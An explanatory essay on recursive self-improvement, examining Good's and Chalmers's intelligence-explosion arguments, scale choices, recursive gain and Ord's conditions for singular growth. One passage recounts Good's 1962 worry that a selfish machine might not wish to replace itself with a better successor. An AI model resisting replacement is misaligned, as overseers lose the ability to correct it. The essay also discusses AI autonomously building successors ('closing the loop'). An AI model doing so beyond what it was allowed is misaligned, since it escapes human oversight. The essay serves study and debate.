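# Growing intelligence gaps between AI generations, and what makes each generation better at building the next

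## What does it mean for one AI generation to build the next?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does the same. If each generation builds a better one quickly enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far above human intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also allows for a process that only multiplies the speed of progress, and for one whose gains soon fizzle out. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how much better each system is than the one that built it, and on whether that margin grows, stays the same or shrinks over generations.

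### Good's argument

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the classic statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

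In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument formally and spells out a step that is easy to miss. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the machine it designs, and to the next.

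Good's definition supports only the first step of this chain, because it compares a machine with people, while each later step compares a machine with the one before it. The chain continues only if greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design, at levels nobody has observed. The steps also don't specify how much better each machine must be than its designer, so even a tiny improvement would satisfy them.

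AI_1 is the first system, AI_2 is the system it helps to build, and AI_n is the nth generation. The gap is the difference in capability between AI_n+1 and AI_n. Suppose four successive generations score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 on some test. The absolute gaps grow from 10 points to 11 to 12.1, while the proportional gap stays at 10%. A claim that gaps are growing is therefore unclear unless the kind of gap is specified. If scores again started at 100 but each absolute gap were half the one before (10 points, then 5, then 2.5), every machine would still design a better one, as Good's argument requires, but no score would ever reach 120.

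The example assumes a scale of intelligence. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and concedes that someone might dispute this. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev (2026) uses a more modest measure. He calculates how many times cheaper AI has made each task in a fixed panel, at the same standard of performance, and averages the logarithms. Halving the cost of every task then adds about 0.69 to the measure, whatever the starting point. On such a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains become equal steps, so absolute gaps that grew from 10 to 12.1 points would appear constant. Burtsev presents the measure as a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal scale of intelligence.

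### What there is to build

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems have such circuitry in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these systems. An artificial neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its weights. Developers choose an architecture, which is the plan for how the units connect. Most leading models use the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of an input. Developers also collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised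 chips for weeks or months.

Pretraining produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Post-training refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so nobody has to mark each attempt. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that over the last year the stages after general pretraining have begun to match and overtake it in computing power used.

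A trained model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. Developers therefore surround it with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop, so it can work through a long task as an agent. Changing the scaffold doesn't require retraining the model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that people can inspect and edit a scaffold, and so can the agent that runs inside it.

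Building a successor means changing some part of this chain. AI_n might write faster training code, filter the data, invent practice problems with automatic checks, propose a different architecture or rewrite the scaffold. A person or an AI must also decide which of these to try. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting their results and deciding which ideas to pursue next.

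An ordinary user can already have an AI system build another one on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) asked an AI system to train from scratch as large a language model as it could in its current environment. It trained a small model without further help. When Conitzer asked for improvements, the system tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that trained it, which Conitzer finds unsurprising given the small scale on which the system could train.

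A system's design capacity is how capable a system it can create, and in this case it was far below the builder's own level. An AI system can evidently carry out every step of making a model and still be unable to build its own successor. Limited resources are part of the reason. Conitzer expects that more capable AI already works inside AI companies with far more computing power and fewer restrictions, and that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for a system to train something more powerful than itself.

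### Editing itself, building another, or sharing the work

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) first imagined a machine building a separate successor. People would teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger ...". Because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" most readily suggests a system that edits its own code or weights, rather than one that designs a successor. Chen and colleagues regard an agent's rewriting of its own scaffold as the most concrete form of such self-editing.

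When AI_n builds a separate system, AI_n itself doesn't change, so it can serve as a baseline for evaluating AI_n+1 or as a fallback if the attempt fails. A system that overwrites its own weights loses both the baseline and the fallback unless it first saves a copy.

In practice, a laboratory of people and AI systems jointly builds a model, then uses it to help build the next, which fits neither picture very well. Burtsev therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its people, computers and testing procedures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development that does not need a single program rewriting its own code. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities, starting with people writing all the code. Further along, agents run code themselves and delegate hours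 of work to other agents. At the far end, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents build and train the models. In mid-2026, Anthropic said it had not reached that end, although Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

Writers disagree about how much of the work humans can do before the term "recursive self-improvement" stops applying. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord applies it even where people still do almost everything. Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and whose members soon realised that they had to be clearer about what they meant. Does it count if AI only speeds up some of the steps? What if AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals? Ord's broad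 usage avoids these disputes by treating the human share of the work as a measurable quantity. But it also covers any laboratory whose programmers use a coding assistant, so the label alone gives little information about what happens next.

### Better at tasks, or better at improving

AI_2 might beat AI_1 at law, chess and translation but be no better at producing AI_3. Even writing better code might not help it produce AI_3 if the laboratory is limited by its choice of experiments or a shortage of chips. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, defined self-improvement as requiring an increase in a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

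Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind introduced the term "recursive gain" in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), along with a precise test for it. An improvement from AI_1 to AI_2 is a recursive gain if it meets two conditions. First, AI_1 must have helped produce AI_2, meaning that altering some part of AI_1 changes how the production goes. Second, AI_2 must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than AI_1 needs, or a larger one with the same work and information.

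Much hangs on the word "comparable". Suppose that AI_1 needed 1,000 units of work to produce AI_2, which scores ten points higher. If AI_2 can turn out another system of its own level for 200 units, a fixed level has become cheaper to reach, and that is all. Sunehag measures each step from the system that takes it, so the relevant figure is what AI_2 needs to produce something ten points better than AI_2. If it needs 800 units, there has been a recursive gain. If it needs 1,500, there has been none, even though AI_2 outperforms AI_1 at everything. (Whether to ask for ten points or ten per cent is once more a choice of scale, and the tester has to settle it in advance.)

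Recursive gain does not require much intelligence. One of Sunehag's examples is a program that looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue. It finds a word by dividing the entries digit by digit, and it keeps the groups it sets aside so that a later search can start from one of them. Over a finite series of requests, each round takes less computation than the one before and brings two more words within reach of a fixed amount of computation. Undoing the first division from a given round makes the next round take as much computation as that one did, which shows that the saving came from the program's own earlier work.

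These savings are also limited. If a step of a given size initially takes w operations, that number can fall at most w − 1 times, since each saving removes at least one operation and some work always remains. Any longer run of recursive gains must involve a different step size or a different amount of outside information. For real AI systems, w is so large that this limit will not constrain progress soon. Still, the limit connects recursive gain to the size of the gaps between generations. If outside information is held fixed, savings on steps of one size must run out, so an open-ended process would eventually have to take larger steps.

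Few existing systems come close to passing this kind of test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, grades the evidence on four levels. For a robot learning to grasp objects, the first level is adjusting its grip during one attempt. At the second, it keeps the better grip for later objects. At the third, it changes how it selects or judges its practice attempts, and keeps that change. At the fourth, somebody verifies that the changed method makes it learn better. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that most of the work it reviews reaches self-improvement but few systems make a recursive update. Chen and colleagues likewise find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they examined concern improvement against a fixed, external standard. So when a paper calls its system self-improving, it usually means that the system gets better at tasks.

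Laboratories use both human and machine work to build AI, which makes the effort harder to compare between generations. Suppose one generation took 10,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours to build, and a comparable step from there takes 4,000 researcher-hours and three million chip-hours. That is a recursive gain when measured in human work but a loss when measured in machine work. Sunehag therefore counts the two separately, and notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as the total machine work per improvement rises, provided that human effort was the constraint.

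Rapid progress, such as a steep rise in test scores, is a poor guide to whether an AI process has begun to amplify itself. In Burtsev's model, more computing power, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether each improvement amplifies the next, and a process that has begun to amplify itself can at first look like ordinary acceleration.

Yudkowsky returned to Good's paragraph in 2013 and treated the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", the return from using intelligence to make more intelligence, as an open problem. The first question it raises is whether the gaps between generations can grow, or must level off or shrink as the systems get better. If they can grow, the second question is what AI_n must pass on to AI_n+1, besides a higher score, for AI_n+1 to take a larger step than AI_n did.

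## Must the gaps between generations grow for intelligence to run away?

In Chalmers's first statement of the argument for an intelligence explosion, the gaps between generations only have to stay above a fixed minimum; they don't have to grow. In his formal version, the minimum is a percentage, so the absolute gaps do grow. It takes some arithmetic to tell whether the two versions disagree or only use different scales.

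### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a system at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He aims to show that AI+ would lead to AI++.

Let AI_1 be the first AI+ and AI_0 its creator. If people build it, AI_0 is us. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ (delta), and one system counts as "significantly more intelligent" than another when it leads by at least δ. From then on, a system earns the name AI_n+1 only if AI_n created it and it is significantly more intelligent than AI_n. The argument has three premises:

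1. If there is an AI+, there is an AI_1.
2. Whenever an AI_n exists, there will be an AI_n+1, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AI_n for every n, there will be an AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. Defeaters are whatever stops a system from using an ability it has: a disaster, a shortage of resources, unwillingness to build a successor, or someone actively preventing it. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, so premise 2 can't be defended by calling it one.

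Premise 2 rests on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its builder can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its builder could create. Suppose people score 100 and AI_1 scores 110, so δ is 10. The best system people can build scores at least 110, since they built AI_1. AI_1 leads people by 10, so its best creation must lead theirs by at least 10, which puts AI_2 at 120 or more. AI_2 then leads AI_1 by at least 10, so AI_3 reaches at least 130, and the scores keep rising even if no step is larger than the one before.

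The assumption here is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers states the thesis in terms of absolute differences, though "proportionate" suggests percentages. Among systems of a certain class, he says, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. So if a system at 100 can design one at 110, the system at 110 can design one at 120.

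A parody in the same reply shows that Good's argument needs the proportionality thesis as an extra premise. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested applying Good's reasoning to teaching. If we trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train a still better one, since training teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same steps as Good's argument, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers doubts that a proportionality thesis holds for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better than another can't necessarily make pupils 10% better at teaching than the other's pupils. The reasons to believe or doubt the thesis for AI design have to come from evidence about research.

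Premise 3 is safer, because if AI++ has some finite score, enough steps of 10 will reach it. Chalmers considers the objection that repeated increases of δ would never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. He proposes to rule this out by making δ a ratio and AI++ a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. On an ordinary numerical scale, a fixed difference would also reach AI++, but more slowly.

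The sequence also doesn't have to be endless. The thesis could hold for only one value of δ, one class of systems, and the first 100 generations, as long as 100 steps of δ produce a large enough increase. Intelligence would rise from 100 to 10,000 in 100 generations if each generation gained 99 points, or if each gained about 4.7% over the last.

### When the minimum gap is a percentage

The formal version replaces intelligence with a parameter G, a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. G might measure programming ability. G′(x) is then the design capacity of a system x for that ability, meaning the highest value of G that x could give to a system it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, relative to people, under two conditions. People must be able to create a system with more of G than they have. And for any two systems a and b further down the chain, if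 a has more of G than b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

A system with 10% more programming ability than another must be able to create something with at least 10% more programming ability than anything the other could create.

Now δ is the ratio of G(AI_1) to G(AI_0), which is 1.1 if the scores are 110 and 100. AI_1 has 1.1 times the ability of AI_0, so its best creation has at least 1.1 times the ability of AI_0's best creation. AI_0's best creation is at least as good as AI_1. Therefore AI_2 can score at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. Repeating the step gives

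G(AI_n) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI_0).

A hundredfold rise therefore takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations at 10% each, 463 at 1%, and seven if each generation doubles G. In the 10% case, the first step adds 10 points and the 49th adds about 970, although every generation improves on its builder by the same percentage.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sums up the induction: if an AI_0 can produce an only slightly more capable AI_1, repeating the process leads to superintelligence after n generations. A slight improvement is enough only because, under the proportionality thesis, the margin doesn't shrink, and n can be very large. If each generation is 0.1% more capable than the last, a hundredfold rise takes 4,608 generations.

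The inequality is also stronger than the phrase "10% each time" suggests. Suppose AI_1 builds an AI_2 that scores 220, twice its own level. AI_2 must then be able to create something at least twice as good as AI_1's best, which means a score of at least 440. If every system builds the best successor it can, each later generation must also at least double the score, so progress can't return to 10% after one lucky breakthrough. The argument doesn't need this stronger condition, because 10% each time is enough, and Chalmers allows that the assumptions can be weakened in several ways.

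Growth by a constant percentage is exponential. As the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out, such growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative ones. Some writers have wanted more. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Growth like that accelerates in percentage terms as well. (These rates are per month, and Chalmers's are per generation. The two match only if all generations take equally long.)

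### Four ways to go on from 100

Here are four sequences that all start at 100 and open with a gap of 10 points.

| Gaps | Score after 10 generations | Score after 100 generations | Generations to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, … | 200 | 1,100 | 990 |
| 10, 11, 12.1, … (10% each time) | 259 | about 1.38 million | 49 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, … (half the last gap) | 119.98 | just under 120 | never |
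| 10, 5, 3.33, … (10/n) | 129 | 152 | more than 10⁴²⁹ |

The steady gaps of 10 points shrink in percentage terms, from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. Returns are diminishing by that measure, but the score has no upper limit.

When the gaps are 10/n, they shrink on both counts, but the score still has no ceiling. Ord makes this point with steps of 1/n. Their sum grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. With gaps of 10/n, the score therefore gains at least five points each time the number of generations doubles. But going from 100 to 200 takes 12,367 generations, so the lack of a ceiling hardly matters in practice.

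A ceiling would also be very hard to detect. If the gaps are 10/n^1.01 instead of 10/n, the score after 100 generations is 151 instead of 152, but it now has a ceiling just under 1,106. With any realistic measurement error, 100 generations of scores would not be enough to distinguish the two sequences.

A ceiling need not prevent superintelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2017), argues that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount. If each generation improves by half the last change, he writes, the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. The total gain is twice the opening gap, so his figure holds only when the opening gap is at most half the starting score. If a system started at 100 with an opening gap of 5,000, and each later gap was half the one before, its score would pass 10,000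 in the seventh generation and level off at 10,100.

An opening gap fifty times the starting score is far-fetched. In a less extreme case, the percentage gain starts at 10% and shrinks by a hundredth of itself each generation, to 9.9%, then 9.8% and so on. The score then has a ceiling of roughly 17,000 times its starting level, and it takes 65 generations to rise a hundredfold, compared with 49 when the gain stays at 10%. The percentages also shrink in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, where a 10% increase leads to 5% and then 2.5%, but if that pattern continues, the score levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

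If the claim is only that each system will be more intelligent than its builder, the gaps just have to be positive. If the claim is that progress has no ceiling, the gaps can shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. Reaching superintelligence, understood as some finite level, only requires the gaps to add up to the distance between the starting level and that one. The gaps must grow only if the claim is that progress per generation accelerates, and anyone making that claim has to say whether they mean points or percentages. An intelligence explosion must also be rapid, which rules out gaps that shrink like 10/n. Whether it is rapid depends, as Ord shows, on how long each generation takes.

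Growing gaps don't rule out a ceiling either. Suppose each generation gains 10% of its score, multiplied by the fraction of the distance to 10,000 that remains. At a score of 100, the gap is 9.9 points, almost the same as in the 10% sequence. The gaps then grow for more than forty generations, peak at about 250 points near the halfway mark, and shrink towards zero. One version of Burtsev's model follows a similar pattern. Improvements feed back into research and amplify one another for a while, but progress gets harder without limit near a frontier, and feedback of limited strength eventually can't compensate. He adds that a major scientific advance might move the frontier. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, warns that even demonstrated gains in the ability to improve over a limited number of generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

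### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called Chalmers's argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one", will reach a limit, as in the 10, 5, 2.5 sequence. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. By definition, every AI_n+1 leads AI_n by at least a fixed positive amount, δ, so the gaps cannot shrink towards zero.

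Suppose AI_1 scores 110, δ is 10, and the best system AI_1 can build scores 115. This system is better than its builder, but by only 5 points, so it doesn't qualify as an AI_2. No AI_2 exists, then, and premise 2 is false at the first step. The definition guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that AI_1 can build a system that scores 120.

Chalmers accepts this. He writes that the key premise can still be questioned, but that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so. This is fair, since the possibility of a shrinking series is no evidence that real gaps shrink, but stipulating δ is no evidence that they don't. An argument is unsound if it has a false premise or if its conclusion doesn't follow, so McDermott's word "unsound" would be accurate if real gaps did fall below δ. On Chalmers's account of the objection, McDermott's mistake was to assume that a mathematical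 fact about series settled whether the gaps between real machines shrink.

McDermott also objected that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument needs an extendible method only for the step from human-level AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. Beyond that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep coming up with new methods, which is again a prediction about design capacity. He says that he has no knockdown argument for AI++ and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what he calls the structure of intelligence space. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on these. The dispute between the two men is therefore about the premise.

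Intelligence can rise without limit even if the gaps have no fixed minimum. Gaps of 10/n, for example, eventually fall below any fixed δ, which violates premise 2, but their sum has no ceiling. McDermott's objection works because his steps shrink exponentially, and shrinking alone does not guarantee a ceiling. Over a finite number of generations, some positive minimum always exists, so its existence proves very little. The smallest of the first ten halving gaps is just under 0.02 points, so all ten exceed a minimum of 0.019, but ten steps of 0.019 guarantee a total gain of only 0.19 points. The version of the argument that covers just 100 generations therefore depends on how large δ is.

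### Growing on one scale, shrinking on another

Whether the gaps grow in any of these sequences depends on the scale used to score the systems. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 have growing gaps of 10 and 11. Their natural logarithms are 4.605, 4.700 and 4.796, and the gaps between these are equal. Taking logarithms again gives 1.5272, 1.5477 and 1.5677, and the gaps shrink from 0.0205 to 0.0201.

This also explains how Chalmers's two versions relate, since a fixed ratio on one scale is a fixed difference on the logarithm of that scale. Someone who thinks the gaps must grow and someone who thinks they need only stay the same may therefore be describing the same machines.

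Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. In the 10% sequence, for example, AI_1's score on the logarithmic scale is 2.07% above AI_0's, but AI_2's is only 2.03% above AI_1's, and the percentages keep falling. The formal inequality no longer holds, so a premise of the argument is false, but its conclusion remains true because the scores still pass every finite level.

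The choice of scale also changes what a hundredfold rise means. On the original scale, it takes the score from 100 to 10,000. On the logarithmic scale, it takes the score from 4.6 to 460.5, which corresponds to an original score of 10²⁰⁰. If the original score grows by the same 10% a generation, it reaches 10,000 in 49 generations and 10²⁰⁰ in 4,784.

To fix this, Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones, so that the multiple chosen for AI++ does amount to superintelligence. We can rank a mouse, an average person and Einstein reasonably well by intuition, but it is much less clear that we can intuit how many times more intelligent one is than another. Thorstad points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times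 more intelligent. He expects many readers to find that implausible, and wants anyone who makes claims of that size to explain what they mean by intelligence.

Chess is a cleaner example because its alternative scales are well understood. Researchers usually rate chess programs with Elo scores. As Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a playing strength defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. By convention, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Ignoring draws, we can imagine four programs, each beating the one before it at those odds.

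| Program | Playing strength | Elo lead over A | Expected wins in 1,000 games against a player of A's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 10 | 400 | 909 |
| C | 100 | 800 | 990 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,200 | 999 |

The gaps between generations are 9, 90 and 900 in playing strength, 400 each time in Elo, and 409, 81 and 9 in games won out of a possible 1,000. According to Ord, papers have contrasted chess with other fields by saying that chess programs improve only linearly, even though the same record is an exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

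Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion uses evidence of this sort. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power had grown exponentially while performance had grown linearly at best in five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction, and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware beneath it, and invites defenders of the explosion to name plausible metrics that improve exponentially. For chess and Go, playing strength measured by the odds of winning is one, but this reply doesn't automatically apply to proteins or weather. To support the proportionality thesis, defenders would also have to show something harder, that a tenfold gain in the odds of winning at chess brings a tenfold gain in something a system can build.

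### Arguing from specific capacities

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property, and Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not assume it is. In this version, G is a self-amplifying capacity, perhaps programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. G and H need not rise in proportion, as long as for any level of H there is some level of G beyond which every system in the chain exceeds that level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows by 10% a generation, then H rises a hundredfold in 73 generations.

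Most of the capacities people care about don't amplify themselves. Chalmers lists doing science and philosophy, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Such a capacity, H, will explode only if it correlates with a capacity that does amplify itself, G, and he regards whether it does as a real question in each case. It isn't obvious that a system better at design would be happier, but it is somewhat more plausible that it could create happier systems. For the argument, it is enough if G correlates with the capacity to create systems that have H.

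This removes the assumption that one number can capture every ability, but G and H still each need a scale. By the paper's definition, a parameter measures a capacity if it gives higher numbers to systems that have more of it, so any renumbering that preserves the order measures the same capacity. For example, McDermott's sequence of 100, 110, 115, 117.5 can be renumbered as 100, 110, 121, 133.1 without changing the order. The new numbers rise by 10% a generation and satisfy the inequality, so the capacity now counts as self-amplifying and will "explode", even though no system will ever reach 120 on the old scale.

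Chalmers mentions in passing that we might also require degrees of the parameter to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". That would block the trick if somebody could specify the correspondence. Without such a correspondence, any endless series of improvements has a self-amplifying parameter, however small the improvements are.

Relabelling G can't make H rise with it, however. If H is the old score, no value of G raises H to 121. The link between G and H is therefore the argument's definite claim about the world, provided that H is measured in units people have a reason to care about, such as the cost of proving a theorem or the number of diseases cured.

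### What survives a change of scale

Multiplying every score by ten changes neither the percentage improvements nor whether the gaps grow. Moving the zero point does change the percentages. Subtracting 90 from scores of 100, 110 and 121 gives 10, 20 and 31. The gaps still grow, from 10 to 11, but the improvements go from 10% each to 100% and then 55%. Percentages are meaningful only on a scale with a real zero. Elo has none, so a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 is not a 10% improvement.

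*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats capability scores as equivalent when they differ only in their unit and zero point, then fixes one canonical scale, which gives claims about acceleration a definite meaning. This doesn't show that the scale is the right one, and a critic who preferred its logarithm could still describe the same progress as steady.

Whether intelligence grows without limit depends less on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures similar when either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar, so the 10% sequence passes every finite level on all three of the scales above. The speed of growth does depend on the scale. A score that squares itself each generation, from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, eventually outpaces growth at any constant percentage, but its base-10 logarithm only doubles each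 generation, from 2 to 4 to 8.

If two measures aren't similar, one can have a ceiling while the other has none. One of Ord's examples compares the average time a system runs between mistakes with the percentage of answers it gets right. Suppose successive systems make one mistake in every 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks. Their success rates are 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The gaps double when measured in tasks per mistake but halve when measured by success rate, forming a converging series like McDermott's. Both descriptions are correct. Even if the time between mistakes went to infinity, the system would only be perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, which is far short of unlimited intelligence.

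Which system is better, and which generation first reaches a given level, are the same on any scale that preserves the order of the systems. If AI_12 is the first system able to design a working chip without help, it is the first on every such scale. Comparing how much work systems need also requires only a ranking of performance levels, since work has its own unit. In Sunehag's terms, one system's grasp of a task dominates another's when it can match every level of performance the other can attain, using no more work. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, because one system does better with a little computation and the other with a lot.

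The definition of AI++ needs more than a ranking of intelligence, because it compares two distances. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. A system as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the mouse scores 199 if distance means difference, and 10,000 if it means ratio. Starting from 100 and growing 10% a generation, it takes 8 generations to reach 199 and 49 to reach 10,000. If the target were instead a list of specific things a superintelligent system must be able to do, the number of generations needed to reach it would be the same on every scale, although that number alone would not determine how many years it would take.

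## How much depends on the time each generation takes?

If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. These would take 49 years at one year each, but less than one year at one week each. Ord calls the time from one system to the successor it helped to build the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If each generation also works faster than the last, generation times shrink, and a very long series of generations might fit into a few years.

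### Machines that speed up their own development

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Once machines could do as much computer science as all human computer scientists together, he reasoned, the next halving would take only two years. His model has two equations:

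dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines, and A is set so that the cost of computing would halve every four years if the community never grew. In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers to the community, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster percentage rate.

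For any positive R, Solomonoff's equations make the community infinite on a definite date. He imagined a time when 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of them, the date would be about 11 years away. If they spent ten times as much, it would be about four and a half years away, and if they spent a tenth as much, it would be more than 21 years away. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail before then, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

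Ord gives a simpler version of the argument, in which AI supplies all the labour. Each doubling of computing speed makes the digital researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Every generation improves on the last by the same 100%, but takes half as long to arrive.

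In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He then judged this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. His equations still reached infinity in a finite time when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but they gave ordinary exponential growth when speed grew in proportion to knowledge.

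Whether the total time has a limit also depends on how quickly the generations speed up. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first. The generations take 24, 6, 2.7 months and so on, and even an infinite number of them would take only about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and the total has no limit. A thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29.

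In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked more closely at the boundary between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity on a finite date. If x grows at a rate of x raised to any power above 1, it reaches infinity on some date, though that date is far off if the power is barely above 1. If x grows at a rate of x × (1 + log x), it eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite on every date. If the rate is x × (1 + log x)², x again reaches infinity on some date. Ord calls growth "singular" if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. In equations like Moravec's, only a narrow range of cases lies between exponential and singular growth.

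### Putting the steps on a calendar

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so that any gain immediately speeds up the next one. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

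Ord therefore treats the loops as separate steps. A_n is the capability after n loops, and T_n is the time the nth loop takes. Capability stays flat during each loop and jumps at the end.

The time each generation takes makes a large difference. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If the growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If capability instead increases once at the end of each year, by the square of its current value, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite.

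Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gaps between generations add up to infinity.

Growth is singular, meaning that capability passes every level within a finite time, exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the intelligence gaps add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gaps add up to a finite total, capability never passes a fixed ceiling, even after infinitely many loops. When both conditions hold, infinitely many loops finish within a finite time, and some finite number of them is enough to pass any level we choose.

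So the gaps don't have to grow if generation times fall quickly enough. Constant gaps of ten points are enough, and so are gaps that shrink like 10/n. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and no growth in the gaps can make up for that.

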